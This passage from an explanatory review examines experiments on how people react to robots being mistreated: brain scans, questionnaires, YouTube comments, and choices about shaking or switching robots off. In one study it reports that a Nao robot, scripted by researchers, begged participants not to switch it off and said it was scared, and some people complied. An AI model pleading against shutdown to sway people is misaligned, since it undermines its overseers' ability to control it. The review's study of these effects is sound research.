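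Cross and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that the overlap between human and robot would grow after the week. They found no such increase in the seven pain-matrix regions they examined, and the response to Cozmo's pain did not increase either. Participants did not report feeling any closer to the robot on a questionnaire. The only detectable change was in the opposite direction to the prediction. In a touch-processing region on each side of the brain, activity after the week rose less for the robot than for the human. Because they tested seven regions, p-values of .01 and .02 are weak support for this difference, and Cross and colleagues want to see it replicated.

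Participants spent an average of 192 minutes with Cozmo. Six fell short of the planned two-hour minimum, but excluding them did not change the brain results. No control group went a week without a robot, so people getting used to the videos could have hidden a small gain from Cozmo's company. With 26 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of nearly 0.6 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The result therefore makes a dramatic effect of one week unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. The study tested for a *change* in overlap, so the result doesn't establish how much overlap there was to begin with.

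Participants rated Cozmo's emotions as less intense than the actor's in both sessions, with a median of 2.6 out of 5 against 3.9. Some of the gap may be because Cozmo's performances were less expressive, rather than because people feel less for robots. When Cross and colleagues chose the videos, they had other people rate them on a scale where −5 meant the most pain. The actor's most painful performance got −4.75, and Cozmo's got −3.25.

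## What makes the reaction stronger or weaker, and whether it changes behaviour

If people react less to Cozmo than to an actor partly because Cozmo imitates pain less convincingly, then a robot's design should affect how sorry people feel for it. Researchers have tested this by varying the robot's shape and the sounds it makes when someone mistreats it.

### Human shape, animal shape or vulnerability

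One theory is that people pity robots more the more human the robots look. Laurel Riek's 2009 film-clip study supports this. According to Tolj and colleagues, participants reported stronger feelings about the abuse of human-like robots than of mechanical ones. Riek's team drew on simulation theory, the idea that we understand others by simulating their experience in our own minds. This is presumably easier when their bodies are like ours.

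Menne expected Pleo to provoke the strongest reaction, although this theory predicts a fairly weak one for a toy dinosaur. She expected this partly because an earlier study of television news had found that violence against innocent animals upset viewers more than violence against humans. She compared Pleo with Reeti, an expressive, cartoonish head on a fixed white body without limbs, and with the Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner. Each of her 243 participants watched a friendly video and a torture video of one robot, which was either switched on in both videos or switched off in both. In the torture videos, someone kicked and punched the robot and strangled it with a plastic bag and a cable.

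| After the torture video | Pleo | Reeti | Roomba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pity for the robot and anger at the torturer (5–25) | 18.4 | 17.8 | 15.0 |
| Negative rating of the video (6–30) | 19.7 | 17.3 | 14.1 |
| Feelings attributed to the robot (10–50, lower means unhappier) | 20.0 | 21.0 | 25.9 |

In Menne's abstract, Pleo ranks first for pity, followed by Reeti and then the Roomba. But the difference between Pleo and Reeti could easily be chance (p = .78), while both clearly drew more pity than the Roomba. Sadness and empathy followed the same pattern. Pleo and the humanlike Reeti differed significantly only in how viewers rated the video itself, rather than the robot in it (p = .03). Empathy scores were no higher for the torture videos than for the friendly ones, so that scale may measure how readily people engage with a robot's feelings of any kind.

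The experiment therefore counts against human-likeness as the only cause, since people reacted at least as strongly to the dinosaur as to a humanlike head. It doesn't show that looking like an animal produces a stronger reaction. The dinosaur and the head both have faces and the Roomba doesn't, which might be enough to explain the result.

Mattiassi, Sarrica and colleagues compared students' empathy for humans, animals, robots and objects in *Degrees of Empathy*, and returned to the question in *What do humans feel with mistreated humans, animals, robots, and objects?* (2021). According to Tolj and colleagues, the victims in this research included a human, a cat, three kinds of robot, a smartphone and a Rubik's cube. The cat got the most empathy. Humanoid and animal-like robots got a moderate amount, and machine-like robots and objects got little or none.

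Tolj and colleagues take the strong reaction to the cat as a sign that perceived vulnerability drives empathy. This may be right, but unlike a robot, a cat is also alive and can feel pain, and many viewers will have lived with one. To isolate vulnerability, researchers would need to change how helpless a robot seems while keeping its shape the same, for instance by telling some viewers that it can easily repair itself.

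In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), Yang, Li and colleagues showed each of 201 adults one of three online videos, all about 35 seconds long. In the first, a person broke the legs off a six-legged "Spider" robot one at a time. In the second, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot, "Two-Foot", until it fell over. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid made by Unitree. Participants answered questions about their emotions, and software analysed their faces through their webcams.

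The robots' ranking depended on the measure. Two-Foot (4.19) and the humanoid (4.12) produced similar levels of self-reported anger, well above Spider (3.04). Two-Foot also produced more guilt than Spider. Yang and colleagues write that the humanoid did too, but that difference was not significant in their own pairwise comparison. Viewers showed an average of 0.42 brief facial expressions of anger for Two-Foot, compared with 0.06 for the humanoid and 0.01 for Spider.

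The facial result is weaker evidence than the questionnaire. An average of 0.42 expressions per viewer could have come from a few people who scowled repeatedly. The software also detected almost no anger in the Spider group, although those viewers reported some.

Yang and colleagues connect the result to the uncanny valley, the hypothesis that robots become unsettling when they look nearly human. Viewers found Two-Foot the most spine-tingling of the robots, and the researchers suggest that this unease increased the urge to protect it. But viewers didn't rate Two-Foot and the humanoid as significantly different in humanness, so it's hard to place one in the valley and the other beyond it. The videos also differed in the kind of abuse and who carried it out. Spider suffered the worst damage but drew the least anger, perhaps because some viewers, including one who called it "excellent training",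 took the dismemberment for an engineering test.

*Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) evidently reports the same experiment as the 2025 paper, not a replication. Both papers cover the same three robots and 201 people, with identical mean age, numbers of men and women, humanness ratings and average anger score. In a new analysis of moral outlook, the researchers divided people by how much more they valued care and fairness than loyalty, authority and purity, and found no sign that this changed the effect of the robot's type.

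In these experiments, people cared less about robots that look like appliances or mechanisms. The results don't show that either a human or an animal shape evokes the most concern. Pleo didn't clearly evoke more concern than Reeti, and Spider also resembles an animal, though one that most people don't find appealing. The vulnerability explanation still lacks a direct test.

### Cries and whimpers

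Menne's team also compared robots that were switched on, and reacted to the abuse, with robots that were switched off. When they were on, Pleo made noises and moved, Reeti moaned and made pained faces that the team had programmed, and the Roomba drove about and hummed. Viewers reported more empathy with robots that were on (21.5 against 18.1 on a scale from 7 to 35) and more sadness after the torture video, but their pity and anger did not detectably differ. Signs of distress therefore strengthen some parts of the reaction, but people also pity a robot that is switched off.

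Marieke Wieringa, a doctoral researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, had participants mistreat robots themselves. The university's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* reports that they sometimes had to shake a robot violently. Some robots did not respond, while others made pitiful sounds or reacted in other ways that people associate with pain. Participants were less willing to shake a robot again if it had seemed to suffer, and Wieringa says they felt guiltier.

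In one test, people could spend less time on a boring task by shaking the robot for longer. Most were willing to shake a silent robot, but once it made pitiful sounds, they chose the boring task.

This choice is better evidence of concern than a questionnaire answer, because people gave something up for it. But the university's account gives no percentages or participant numbers, so the size of the effect is unclear. Some people may also have wanted to stop an irritating noise. Repeating the test with a robot that gave an equally irritating beep when shaken would help separate annoyance from pity, though the reports of guilt already suggest that annoyance wasn't the only reason.

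Wieringa warns that companies could exploit such feelings, for example by selling a new version of the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet that many owners became obsessed with, and charging people to feed it. She wants governments to regulate when robots and chatbots may express emotions, but she opposes a complete ban because emotional robots might be useful in therapy. Most of her participants thought that robots should respond realistically to mistreatment, to signal that violence is not OK.

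Her experiments didn't test whether a robot's whimper makes people spend money. But if a whimper can make people accept a dull task for a robot they have just met, it is reasonable to worry about how it could influence the owner of a robot pet, especially a child or a lonely person.

### What people write on YouTube

Tolj and colleagues collected 103,413 comments on 13 popular YouTube videos of robot abuse, partly because people who comment there, unlike participants in a laboratory, mostly don't know that researchers are interested in their reactions. The robots were humanoids, animal-like robots and cart-shaped delivery robots. Some videos showed bullying, while others were demonstrations in which engineers pushed or kicked a robot to show how well it kept its balance.

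The researchers used six computer models to label each comment as positive, neutral or negative. One looks up words in a list of emotional scores, two are language models trained on tweets, and three are small general-purpose language models. All six gave the same label to only 27,427 comments (26.5%). Disagreement was to be expected, since the two people who labelled a sample of 900 comments agreed only about 76% of the time. Sarcasm and references to films were hard for both people and models to label.

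Among the comments on which all six models agreed, negative ones were clearly the most common for every type of robot. The type made hardly any difference (Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.032). Commenters sympathised even with the delivery carts, which have little more than LED eyes and a human name, and the phrase "poor Austin" appeared 224 times.

A "negative" comment isn't necessarily sympathetic, though, because the general-purpose models were instructed to put pity, anger at the abuser and jokes about the robots' future revenge in the same category. Tolj and colleagues conclude that most of the comments they analysed express concern for the robots' well-being, but these labels can't establish that. The common phrases are more informative. Among the comments on which all six models agreed, the negative ones contained many expressions such as "feel bad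 robot" and "stop bullying", and no references to science fiction.

The finding that robot type made almost no difference is also weaker evidence than the huge number of comments suggests. About 46% of them came from a single video of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics. Differences between the videos could hide an effect of the robots' shape, and commenters choose what to watch and often copy one another. The analysis does show that people also pity robots when no experimenter has asked them about it.

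### From feeling to conduct

A review by Chin and colleagues, citing an experiment by Kate Darling and colleagues, reports that concern for robots makes people hesitate more before striking one. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes an experiment in which people were less inclined to hit a robot with a hammer if they were given a backstory about its personality and experiences. Since a backstory doesn't change the robot's body or behaviour, this suggests that what people have heard about a robot can affect how they treat it, although people who hesitate may still strike it.

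Horstmann and colleagues let 85 participants, nearly all students, choose whether to switch off Nao, a small humanoid robot. The participants first spent about ten minutes with Nao, planning a week and answering questions about their preferences. Nao was chatty and told jokes with some participants, but stuck to the task with others. An experimenter then said over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao begged about half of them not to and said it was scared.

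Of the 43 people who heard the robot plead not to be switched off, 13 left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. Those who switched off a protesting robot also took longer to do it, averaging 10.0 seconds compared with 4.7 seconds when the robot did not protest. The delay was longest when the robot had previously been businesslike (14.4 seconds), perhaps because its sudden display of fear surprised people.

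Pity was only one of the reasons people gave for leaving Nao on. Some felt sorry for it or didn't want to go against its will, but others were curious about what it would do next, worried about making a mistake, or pointed out that they had a choice. Of the 43 people, 30 switched it off anyway.

People's feelings about a robot may not predict how they treat it. People liked the chatty robot more, and those who liked it more felt more stress after the decision, but they were not detectably more likely to leave it on.

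Orders can widen this gap. Menne described a scenario to 129 people in which a Nao robot orders them to punish Pleo, and about 20% said they would definitely obey. She then staged a similar scene with 119 people and real robots, in which Nao told them to shake Pleo by the tail. All but one did, although participants reported more empathy for a Pleo that reacted than for one that didn't. The 20% excludes people who thought they would *probably* obey, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Still, the near-total obedience fits what Bartneck and Hu found with electric shocks.

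A robot's distress signals can change what people do when they are free to choose, but they seem to have much less effect when a person or another robot gives an order. Chin and colleagues cite research in which bystanders considered it wrong to bully a robot but were less likely to intervene than when the victim was human.

### Judging the same abuse of a human and a robot

In most comparisons of human and robot victims, the two videos differ in more than the victim. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, avoided this by using a spoof in which engineers torment an Atlas robot until it fights back. Corridor Digital, the video production company that made it, had generated the robot by computer and used a human actor to perform its movements, so it also had footage of people doing the same things to a man.

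Bartneck and Keijsers cut both versions into 14 clips of abuse, ranging from insults to gunfire, and two clips of the victim fighting back. Each participant saw only the human or only the robot and rated how acceptable the behaviour was, from 1 ("forbidden") to 7 ("required"). The researchers excluded 39 people who had seen the film before or found it unrealistic, leaving 127.

Participants rated abuse of the human 2.40 on average and abuse of the robot 2.53, both between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". The difference was not statistically significant (p = .275). A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.1 to +0.4 for the difference. A large difference on this scale is therefore unlikely, which makes this null result more informative than most of those from the brain scans. When the excluded participants were included, abuse of the robot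 was rated slightly more acceptable than abuse of the human, at 2.61 against 2.41 (p = .076).

But similar ratings don't necessarily mean that people consider the two acts equally bad. Someone who sees only the robot may call kicking it "unacceptable" by the standards for treating expensive equipment, while someone who sees only the man will use the standards for assault. If the same person rated both acts, the ratings might differ much more.

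In the clips where the victims fought back, however, people found this more acceptable from the human (3.74) than from the robot (2.99), and they saw the robot's violence as more abusive. Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people grant robots protection from harm but not a right to self-defence, much as they do with animals. The researchers also think this difference makes it more likely that viewers condemned the abuse of the robot because they saw it as humanlike, rather than because they consider abusive behaviour immoral in itself. That inference seems doubtful, because viewers who saw the robot as humanlike should have been readier to excuse it for fighting back.

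### Pity without belief

Many people condemn the abuser without thinking that the robot has been harmed. One participant quoted by Yang and colleagues asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" This worry concerns the bully's character and future victims, and it would make sense even if robots felt nothing. Others felt sorry for the robot and were puzzled by their reaction. One wrote, "I did feel bad, but that robot has no feelings." Another considered the treatment morally acceptable but still felt hurt by it.

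Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube!*, measured compassion for a robot separately from belief that it has a mind. They showed people videos of Atlas or of Spot, a doglike robot, either demonstrating its abilities or being treated roughly by a human. Viewers who saw someone mistreat Atlas thought it deserved more compassion and protection than viewers who saw it unharmed (p = .002), but they did not rate its capacity for pain, feelings or consciousness detectably higher. The unharmed Spot seemed more conscious than Atlas, yet a mistreated Atlas got more compassion than a mistreated Spot. The videos differed in more than the abuse, since the unharmed Spot opened a door, which is impressive for a robot dog. Even so, the results are hard to explain if compassion simply follows belief in a mind.

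The two may still influence each other. Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, found that harm increased how much mind people attributed to artificial victims in illustrated scenarios. According to Radboud University's account of Wieringa's research, people can also become slightly more inclined to believe that a robot is in pain. Researchers therefore have to ask viewers directly if they want to know what they believe.

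Even a firm belief that a robot is suffering would be weak evidence that it is, since a program can produce signs of distress, as Pleo's does when it whimpers. The participants in Bartneck and Keijsers's experiment who condemned the shooting of Atlas were reacting to a computer-generated robot.
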